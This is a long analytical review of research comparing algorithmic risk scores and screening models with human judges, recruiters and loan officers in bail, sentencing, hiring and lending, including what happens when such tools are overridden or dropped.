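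The PSA would have done worse on its own than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, more than the judge imposed, and many of the additional defendants would have stayed out of trouble without it. The excess was especially large for non-white defendants. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. That is weak evidence about today's much more capable models, although a better model would still have only the same few facts to work with.

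The choice between the judge and the PSA depends partly on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For preventing missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without it. For preventing violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35, so the judge was clearly better even for someone who considers a wrongful release twice as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Below these thresholds, the data didn't show which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

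The best rule the researchers found for using the tool was to show its recommendation only for defendants with high scores on all three risks. This would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases.

### Why the two results differ

Angelova and colleagues found that a tool would beat most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a tool would do worse than a judge. Much of the disagreement may come from the thresholds they used. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the tool released as many people as each judge, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged.

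An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 defendants, 20 would miss court if released without bail.

| Who decides | Given cash bail | Bail was unnecessary | Wrongly released without bail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The same tool does worse than the judge at its own threshold but better when it uses the judge's threshold. A court that saw only the first comparison might withdraw a tool that it could have fixed by changing the threshold. Nobody has shown that this would have worked in Dane County, because the trial doesn't establish whether the PSA ranked defendants better than the judge did. But a court could easily check whether a different threshold would help before giving up on a score.

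The tools also differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk scores in use are simple points systems, not machine learning. Across studies of six American pretrial tools, a person who went on to commit misconduct scored as riskier than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local records and updated it several times, and its scores predicted almost as well as a much more complex model. A court can't assume that a tool from elsewhere will do as well on its own defendants.

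The results may also depend on the judges and their working conditions. In the Wisconsin study, the same judge decided cases with and without the score, so the result could largely reflect one person's skill. If about one judge in ten can beat a good tool, this Dane County judge may be one of them. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a printed report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. A judge with more time might make better use of a hearing.

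The two studies also defined decisions differently. The Dane County study counts it as a mistake to set cash bail for someone who would have come to court, even if that person pays at once and goes home. The study of the mid-Atlantic city would count the same person as released. The Dane County finding about unnecessary bail therefore does not directly measure unnecessary jailing.

The choice between judges and tools may not have to be all-or-nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of New York bail records by Ashesh Rambachan, which found that an algorithm did better than judges when it replaced them only in the kinds of decision where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in every decision, whether it did better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

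### Sentencing in Virginia

A tool's effect on sentencing is harder to evaluate than its effect on bail, because judges have reasons for a sentence other than risk. A bail judge who jails a low-risk defendant has usually made a mistake, but a judge may give a low-risk offender a long sentence because they believe the crime deserves it.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, mainly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations, according to a summary of their study by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Age, marital status and job were associated with departures towards shorter sentences, but Black defendants got longer ones, which may reflect bias. In such cases a formula that judges could not override might have narrowed the racial gap.

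Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This is roughly the trade-off Virginia's legislature had asked for. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so it may understate the rise in reoffending.

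The score's influence on Virginia's judges faded over time. They seem to have done the opposite of what lawyers often fear, which is that judges will come to rely on a score and stop thinking for themselves. Angelova and colleagues cite several other studies, including earlier work by Stevenson on Kentucky, that found frequent overrides in criminal justice. Laboratory participants can also resist an algorithm's advice. In one experiment in the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing the advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm.

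### Did racial gaps grow when courts adopted scores?

Researchers matched 2,570 Black and white defendants in Indiana who had a risk assessment with two groups of similar defendants who didn't, one of 1,527 people and one of 3,107. The defendants with an assessment had better release outcomes. The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed by race, although many critics expect risk scores to widen racial disparities and the state's tool predicted less accurately for Black defendants. The state still had racial gaps in release rates, bond amounts and days in jail.

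If those results are right, withdrawing the tool because of its unequal accuracy could have left Black defendants worse off. However, the matching could account only for recorded differences, so the people officials assessed may already have had better prospects.

Data from the federal courts cover a longer period but allow a weaker comparison. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, examined 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024. Pretrial officers in these courts recommend release or detention, and judges agree 87% of the time. Officers were 68% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white ones at the start of the period, and 17% more likely by the end.

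The courts introduced a risk tool in 2009, and October 2011 was the first month in which officers completed it before the hearing in more than half of cases. The racial gap had been growing slightly until then, but it dropped that month and continued to shrink. A 2014 rule that counted the assessment towards officers' official workload made no further significant difference.

The timing fits the idea that the tool made officers more consistent. But every district adopted it, so there was no comparison group, and Lowenkamp and colleagues say they can't show it caused the change. Lowenkamp also helped develop the tool.

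Their measure, the detention rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants, can also fall simply because more people of both races are detained. If officers recommended detaining 42% of Black defendants and 25% of white ones, the ratio would be 1.68. If they instead recommended detaining 82% and 70%, it would fall to 1.17, although the gap would shrink only from 17 percentage points to 12 and far more people of both races would be in jail. Federal detention did rise over these years, to more than two-thirds of defendants. The researchers adjusted for this and found similar results, so the rise probably doesn't explain the whole decline in the ratio. But a smaller ratio doesn't help anyone who is in jail and would have been free under the old system.

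Reviews of many such studies are mildly favourable to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and others, covering 22 studies, in which risk tools were associated with odds of incarceration 0.63 times as high. If courts had been locking up 40% of people, that would lower the figure to about 30%. The odds of reoffending were also lower, at 0.85 times as high. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team considered the evidence weak. In a 2024 review of 21 studies, Spencer Lawson and others found little sign that the tools worsened racial disparities, but they also noted a shortage of good research.

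### The turn against risk scores

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for bail reform, supported risk scores until 2020, when it called on courts to stop using any of them before trial. Lowenkamp and colleagues quote its argument that the tools "are derived from data reflecting structural racism and institutional inequity" and deepen that inequity.

The first half of this argument is plausible, since a criminal record partly reflects where police choose to patrol. But judges and pretrial officers read the same records. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite research that links racial disparities in officers' decisions to their heavy reliance on criminal history. A court that drops its score but still shows judges the record is still using the biased data. It no longer fixes in advance how much each item counts, so some judges may give old arrests more weight than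 the formula did.

The institute pointed to New Jersey, where the jail population had nearly halved after a reform that included a risk tool, but its racial makeup had stayed the same. Anyone who hoped the tool would shrink the racial gap had reason to be disappointed. But if a jail holding 600 Black people and 400 others halves its population without changing those shares, it will hold 300 Black people and 200 others. Black people will still make up 60% of the jail, but their number will have fallen by 300, compared with 200 for everyone else.

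New Jersey changed its bail rules at the same time, so the tool may have had little to do with either the smaller jail population or the unchanged shares. Anyone recommending that the state keep the reform and drop the tool would first need to know what its judges would do under the new rules without a score.

Ohio decided not to require its courts to use risk tools. That decision didn't by itself make any court stop using one, although it is sometimes grouped with withdrawals. A state that leaves the choice to each court could learn a lot by comparing courts that use a tool with those that don't, if it accounted for other differences between them.

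### What might happen if a court dropped its score

The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covers bail, sentencing and parole but describes no study that measured detention, rearrests and racial disparities before and after a court or parole board gave up a tool. Their search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. There is little evidence on parole even for tools in use. The only parole system they describe is one that Pennsylvania's board used. It was also the only real-world example they found of advanced machine learning being used to predict crime.

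The city that Angelova and colleagues studied stopped using its tool for a time in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews that the assessment relied on. The study's data end then. It would be hard to learn much from the period that followed, because the pandemic also changed how many people police arrested, how courts worked and how dangerous it was to keep someone in jail.

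Dropping a tool may not fully reverse the effect of adopting it. If release rates rose by 5 points when judges started using a score, they might fall by less when it was dropped, because judges may have learned from it which facts matter. Where judges have gradually stopped following a tool, as in Virginia, dropping it might change very little. The Wisconsin trial suggests that dropping the score might also change little in Dane County, although the judge in the trial still saw it in half the cases.

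Withdrawing risk scores could have a larger effect in other courts, because judges would lose the protection from blame that a lenient recommendation may give them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* puts the effect of such recommendations in marginal cases at 30 to 40%, while another version of the research puts it at 50%. Withdrawal would be most likely to hurt defendants whom a nervous judge could reasonably either release or detain.

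A court could measure the effect of dropping a risk score by withdrawing it in stages, with a lottery to decide which judges or shifts lose it first. It could then compare similar defendants with and without the score at the same time, under the same laws. It would also have to look beyond the rearrest rate. Suppose that with the score, judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and police rearrest 12 of them, or 15%. Without it, judges release 70 and police rearrest 9, or about 13%. Judges would have jailed 10 more people to prevent 3 rearrests, and the other 7 would not have been rearrested if released. The rearrest rate alone would show only that releases had become safer.

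## What happened in hiring when automated screening was used, overridden or dropped?

Amazon's CV-screening software is probably the best-known biased hiring tool that an employer has dropped. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on CVs the company had received over ten years. The software rated candidates from one to five stars.

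Most of the CVs that Amazon's models learned from came from men. The models learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon noticed the bias by 2015 and edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but it couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year before the public heard about the tool, so it wasn't responding to bad press.

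The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. An employer should drop a tool like that even if the errors fall equally on men and women, unless its recruiters do no better than chance.

It is unclear what changed when Amazon dropped its recruiting tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin doesn't report how fairly or accurately the recruiters chose. They may have been rejecting good female candidates for years, in which case the models had learned their bias and dropping the tool left it in place. Or few women may have applied, leaving the models with too few examples, and the recruiters may have been fairer than the software.

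### How employers treat matched applications

Researchers can measure discrimination by employers directly with matched-application experiments, in which they send out invented applications that are equivalent except for a detail such as the name, then count the replies. Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes an early example by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

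The gap was much smaller in a later experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American firms. The firms contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%.

Firms varied widely around that average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. An employer thinking of going back to its recruiters therefore needs its own figures, because they may discriminate much more or much less than the national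 average.

These figures also aren't a purely human baseline, because the firms took applications through websites and software may have screened some of them. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the companies that supplied the websites, which suggests that screening algorithms don't explain why some firms discriminated more than others. Software could still have contributed to the average gap. Since the applicants were fictitious, the experiment can't show how many good workers the firms missed.

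### When a model can learn past recruiters' bias

A model trained on biased human decisions will not always repeat the bias. Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that whether it does depends on how noisy those decisions were.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The candidate from group A would pass the interview 30% of the time and the candidate from group B 60% of the time, but the recruiter is biased towards A and only occasionally picks B, for irrelevant reasons such as mood. The employer's records show only who received a job offer, so a candidate who never had an interview looks the same as one who failed it. A model trained on these records always picks the candidate from the group with the higher recorded success rate.

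| How often the recruiter picks B | Recorded success, group A | Recorded success, group B | Model's choice | Recruiter's picks who pass | Model's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0% | A | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 24% | 12% | A | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 18% | 24% | B | 42% | 60% |

If the recruiter never picks B, the model copies the recruiter exactly. If the recruiter picks B 20% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it stops making these occasional good picks without having learned from them. If the recruiter picks B more than a third of the time, the records favour B and the model overcomes the bias. The greater B's real advantage, the less often the recruiter has to pick B for this to happen.

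An employer could therefore run a noise audit before building a model, to see whether the model is likely to reduce bias or preserve it. Cowgill also warns against choosing a model for predicting past decisions well, because a nearly perfect fit may mean the recruiters were consistent and the model has copied them.

The employer in the example could do better by recording who had an interview. The records would then show that B candidates passed 60% of their interviews, even if few were interviewed. But this works only if the B candidates who got interviews were chosen at random. If the recruiter interviewed only the most impressive ones, their pass rate would overstate how well the rest would do. Random selection also won't help if interviewers are so biased against group B that they fail its good candidates.

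### A coin flip at a software employer

Cowgill tested the idea at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. The model used the same CVs that human screeners saw. Like the records in the example, its training data counted applicants who weren't interviewed as failures.

The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that around 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly chose half of these for a guaranteed interview and left the other half to the screeners. The screeners and interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

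Screeners gave interviews to about half of the candidates whom the model had approved. Guaranteeing these candidates an interview added another 30 interviews for every 100 of them, all for people the screeners would have rejected, usually for lacking qualifications. The added candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had chosen. They accepted about 87% of the offers they received, a higher rate than other candidates. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured crudely by lines of code added and deleted.

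The group left to the screeners is a good guide to what would happen if the company dropped the model, because it shows how similar applicants fared without it. For every 100 applicants the model approved, going back to the screeners would save the company 30 interviews, but it would make about 11 fewer offers and 10 fewer hires. The people it missed would often have no referral, no degree from an elite college or no earlier experience. The model also picked more women and members of racial minorities than the screeners did.

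In Cowgill's data, the weight the model gave a characteristic often had the opposite sign from the model's effect on people with that characteristic. A model can mark candidates down for inexperience and still get more of them interviews, if the screeners it overrules mark them down further. An auditor who read the model's formula could therefore have concluded the opposite of what happened.

The experiment covered one job in one location, and the company made an offer to anyone who passed. An employer with ten vacancies would have had to turn someone else away for each extra person it hired. The experiment also only added interviews, so it doesn't show what would happen if the company let the model reject people by itself.

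### Managers who overrode a test

The screeners in Cowgill's experiment didn't see the model's scores, but the managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) saw an algorithm's rating of each applicant and could ignore it. They worked at 15 firms and hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their answers to an online questionnaire.

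The firms introduced the test in some locations before others, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it over the same period. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The longer stays mattered to these firms because the typical worker left after only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

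The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something the test had missed, those who made the most should have hired the best workers. Some firms also recorded output per hour, and there the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

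This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks the same in the data as one who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this and for the chance that some managers had unusually weak green applicants. Green workers stayed longer than red ones but produced about the same amount per hour, so a firm that cared only about output would lose little by dropping the test.

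For a firm that wants people to stay, the two results together favour keeping the test and limiting exceptions.

### Models that try unfamiliar candidates

A model that always applies the same rule removes the random variation in hiring decisions that future models could learn from. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested a model that deliberately picks some candidates of kinds the employer has rarely interviewed.

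The researchers built three models using past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where only 10% of the people interviewed received an offer, according to MIT Sloan. The first model was trained on past data and then stayed fixed, while the second kept updating as results came in. The third also updated, but added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose it predicts that 12% of one kind of candidate will succeed, give or take 2 points, and 10% of a less familiar kind, give or take 6 points. It ranks them by the top of each range, 14% and 16%, so the less familiar candidate gets the interview. If such candidates do badly, the range narrows and the bonus shrinks.

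All three models picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's own screeners had picked. The two conventional models chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, but the exploring model chose more. A company that had tried only a conventional model would have seen a conflict between quality and diversity. It might have gone back to its screeners to protect diversity, even though changing how the model chose candidates would have served both aims better.

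The researchers ran the models on old records, so they had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. In actual use, a model would also select some people for interviews who turn out to be unsuitable, and a small employer might never hire enough people to benefit from what the model learned.

### Interviews led by AI

Automation has since moved from reading CVs to talking with applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's 2025 paper *Voice AI in Firms* describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a separate test.

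Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants were about half as likely to report gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one.

The human interviewers were the firm's own recruiters doing their normal work, so this is an unusually direct measure of the process the firm would fall back on. Returning to human interviewers would have led to roughly one fewer offer for every 100 applicants. But the AI only gathered information for people to judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the AI decided whom to hire. The jobs also had high turnover and fairly standard interviews, and recruiters may compare better with the AI when filling senior posts.

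### What employers do when they lose information

Many American states and cities have "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, or laws that limit credit checks on applicants. Like dropping an automated screening system, these laws remove something employers had relied on and leave people to decide without it.

If employers can't ask about criminal records, they may guess based on an applicant's group. Suppose 10% of the applicants from one group have a record and 30% from another. An employer that wants to avoid people with records may avoid the second group altogether. That harms the 70% of the group who have no record and could previously have proved it.

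Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect of banning employers from asking about criminal records on job applications in their 2018 article *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect. At employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. But the question had been a serious barrier to applicants with records. Where employers asked it, applicants without a record received 63% more callbacks than those with one.

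The bans' effect on actual employment is less clear. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that the bans reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by about 5%. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected mistakes in that study's coding of the laws. The estimate from one national survey hardly changed, but a much larger survey no longer showed a clear effect. Terry-Ann Craigie found that bans helped people with convictions get public-sector jobs, and saw no sign of harm to young minority men. So employers' first responses to applications changed a lot in one experiment, but the wider harm may have been small or absent.

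Bans on credit checks had similarly mixed effects. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that the bans made Black jobseekers less likely to find work. Other researchers found that employment rose in neighbourhoods with very low credit scores, but that employers asked for more education and experience instead and that Black workers did relatively worse.

Adding information about applicants can also turn out better than critics expect. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a retailer that introduced a job test on which minority applicants scored lower on average. Workers hired using the test stayed longer, and the share of minority hires did not fall. Managers had apparently already been screening for much the same qualities, but less accurately.

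The effects of these laws are a better guide to dropping some screening tools than others. The test that Hoffman and colleagues studied gave managers information they couldn't find on a CV, so dropping it would take that information away, much as a ban would. Cowgill's model used only the CV. If the company dropped it, its screeners would go back to weighing the same facts badly. But because they would lose no information, they would have no new reason to guess from an applicant's race.

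### Screening by language models

Employers can now ask a general language model to rate a CV without training their own. Auditors test these systems with matched applications, the same method economists use to test employers.

Audits of language models have produced different results. In a 2025 audit that used about 361,000 invented CVs, Jiafu An and colleagues found that the models tended to score women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar white men. At a typical cut-off, this would change a candidate's chance of selection by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, also in 2025, found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias in artificial tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Employers therefore have to test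 a model with their own instructions and job descriptions, and test again when they change models. Newer models have already replaced those in both audits.

The gap of 1 to 3 points is about the size of the one Kline and colleagues found at large employers, but the comparison is rough because the jobs, applications and cut-offs differ. Neither audit gave the same CVs to recruiters.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. In that setting, switching off a biased tool would have removed the bias. But people in an online study may guess that it concerns race, and the matched-application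 experiments show that real employers don't always treat applicants equally.

### The case against Workday

The largest legal test of automated screening concerns Workday, whose recruiting software is used by thousands of employers. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, some within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

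In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed provisionally on behalf of a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, describes a June 2026 ruling that denied most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss. The court accepted that, under California law, a software company could be directly liable for discrimination it commits on an employer's behalf. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action. The judge will hear arguments on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

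Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises an argument in Workday's reply that in effect compares employers with and without the AI. Workday argued that the plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't, and that they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups.

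This is fair evidence that many of these people might have been rejected anyway, but poor evidence that the AI makes no difference, because people join such a lawsuit when they haven't got the job. Suppose employers with the feature reject 950 of every 1,000 older applicants and employers without it reject 900. The feature would have halved older applicants' chances, but statements from rejected applicants would look the same in both groups. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, ideally from before and after employers switched the feature on. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the data its opponents obtained don't include applicants' ages.

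If the plaintiffs win, many employers may switch these features off and would then have to handle applications some other way. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Recruiters who can't read everything might stop after the first hundred CVs, search for keywords or favour people whom colleagues recommend. Each shortcut could disadvantage older or Black applicants, and the lawsuit isn't designed to measure those effects.

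### Testing a reversion before making it

None of the field studies followed an employer that had switched its tool off. Cowgill, Hoffman and colleagues, and Jabarian and Henkel did measure what people achieved without the tool, so the employers they studied had good grounds for predicting what they would lose by dropping it. There are no such figures for Amazon's return to its recruiters, and there would be none if Workday's customers switched its features off.

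An employer could get its own figures fairly cheaply with a version of Cowgill's design, in which recruiters and the tool screen the same applicants independently. If they agreed on 900 of 1,000 applicants, those 900 would fare the same under either process. To compare the two, the employer would only need to interview the other 100, or a random sample of them, using interviewers who didn't know whether the recruiters or the tool had picked each applicant.

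## What happened in lending when models replaced loan officers, or the reverse?

Unlike most employers, lenders have already tested models and people side by side, in their case models and loan officers. They are also well placed to learn from these tests, because borrowers usually repay or default within a few years, and payment records show how much each bad loan cost.

Lenders know much less about the people they turn away, because they only see repayment on loans they make. This is called the selective labels problem. Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid, but the other lender's terms may have been different. Researchers can therefore count bad loans fairly well, but they have to estimate how many good borrowers went without a loan, which is the error applicants care about most.

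### Two million applications for car loans

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest American car lenders. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned half of its applications to an automated system and the other half to its underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The automated system used a regression equation, while the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted risks into tiers.

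The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of about 7%. The underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones.

Part of the problem was that the underwriters were trying to win business. Car dealers send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter has to make an attractive offer to get the loan. This lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that line and gave them lower interest rates. Among loans just below the line, the machine's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. The lender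 might have closed some of this gap by changing its underwriters' incentives.

The machine also set interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average than underwriters did, about $44 a year for every $10,000 owed. If the lender had gone back to underwriters, it would have lost money, but some borrowers would have saved money.

A lower default rate also doesn't prove that applicants got better decisions. Like the rearrest rate in bail, it can fall because the lender turned away more people, including some who would have repaid. To check for this, we would need to know how many loans each side made, but the main results of the car loan experiment are averages per loan.

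### Letting lenders adjust the score

A lender can also keep its model and let people change the result. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses selling on credit. They gave a random half of these businesses a slider for adjusting the score. According to Sutherland's (2021) summary in *Technology is changing lending*, late payments fell further and customers placed larger orders when businesses departed from the recommended credit limit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the benefit was greatest for private companies without social media accounts.

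In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, most judges made things worse by overriding the score. One likely reason for the difference is that suppliers, unlike judges, deal with their customers regularly, lose their own money if customers don't pay, and find out fairly soon.

What lenders tell staff about a model may also affect their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

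### A lender that brought loan officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company put people back in charge of the final decision, with the AI advising them.

The company did this because its AI was rejecting so many applicants that the business struggled to grow, not because of bias or bad predictions. The AI had charged risky applicants higher interest, but Chinese regulators had capped rates, so it rejected them instead. The loan officers were new hires, not the people who had made the decisions before 2021, so the company's old records were a poor guide to how well the new officers would do.

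The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and does some of its analysis with language models and image recognition. It recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

| Average for approved loans | AI's recommendation | Loan officers' decision |
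|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit per loan (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's for 52% of loans, but a few large losses made their average profit slightly lower.

But the estimate for the AI is probably too favorable, because it assumes that borrowers would have repaid just as reliably at the AI's higher interest rates and includes profits on loans the AI would have refused. On its own, the AI would have approved only 39 of every 100 loans in the data. If the other 61 were profitable on average, the company made more money by approving them, unless it could have lent the same money to more profitable borrowers. The data cover only approved loans, so they can't show how many good applicants the officers rejected.

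Chen and colleagues also found that the officers did better when their notes covered things the AI couldn't easily learn, such as a borrower's relationship with suppliers or a son's offer to share the interest payments. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. They also did slightly worse in the half-hour before dinner.

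### When the pandemic made the models out of date

The car loan experiment took place in fairly normal times, but Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and manual car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, applicants just above certain credit score cutoffs were noticeably more likely to get an automated decision than those just below. Applicants on either side of a cutoff were otherwise similar, so Khoei could use these jumps in automation to estimate its effect.

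Before the pandemic, automated loans showed no significant difference in defaults. Afterwards, they were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. That figure can hardly describe a typical loan, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted in that time. The estimate applies only to the small group of applicants, about 8 in every 100, for whom crossing one of the lines changed who made the decision.

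A more believable estimate comes from a broader comparison, in which default rates within three years rose 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people. The two groups differ in other ways, but the direction is the same as in the narrower comparison. Khoei's explanation is that underwriters knew government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off. The models were trained on older data and did not adjust for either change. The underwriters also made smaller and shorter loans, so some of their advantage came from caution, which may have left some reliable borrowers without the loan they wanted.

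Lenders that used both methods shifted only 2.6 percentage points of their loans to human underwriters. Khoei attributes the small size of the shift to a shortage of underwriters, who take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift the work to. In the third year the gap in defaults narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models with newer data. By then, a lender that had spent those years rebuilding a human department might no longer have needed it.

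### Prices and access for minority borrowers

A profitable model can still treat some groups unfairly. Researchers can check for this in mortgages partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take on the default risk of many American loans for a set price. If a lender then charges different interest rates to two borrowers with the same risk, default risk can't be the reason.

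Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about the same at online lenders as at traditional ones. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the gap was smaller at online lenders in some periods. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the gap at 0.079 percentage points for loans to buy a home, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

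So switching from a loan officer to an algorithm didn't reliably bring fair prices, and switching back wouldn't either. The algorithms looked better on approvals. The 2019 version of Bartlett and colleagues' paper estimated that discrimination had denied minority applicants between 740,000 and 1.3 million approvals from 2009 to 2015, but they found no such discrimination at online lenders. Approvals are harder to study than prices, because a lender may refuse someone for a good reason that isn't in the data.

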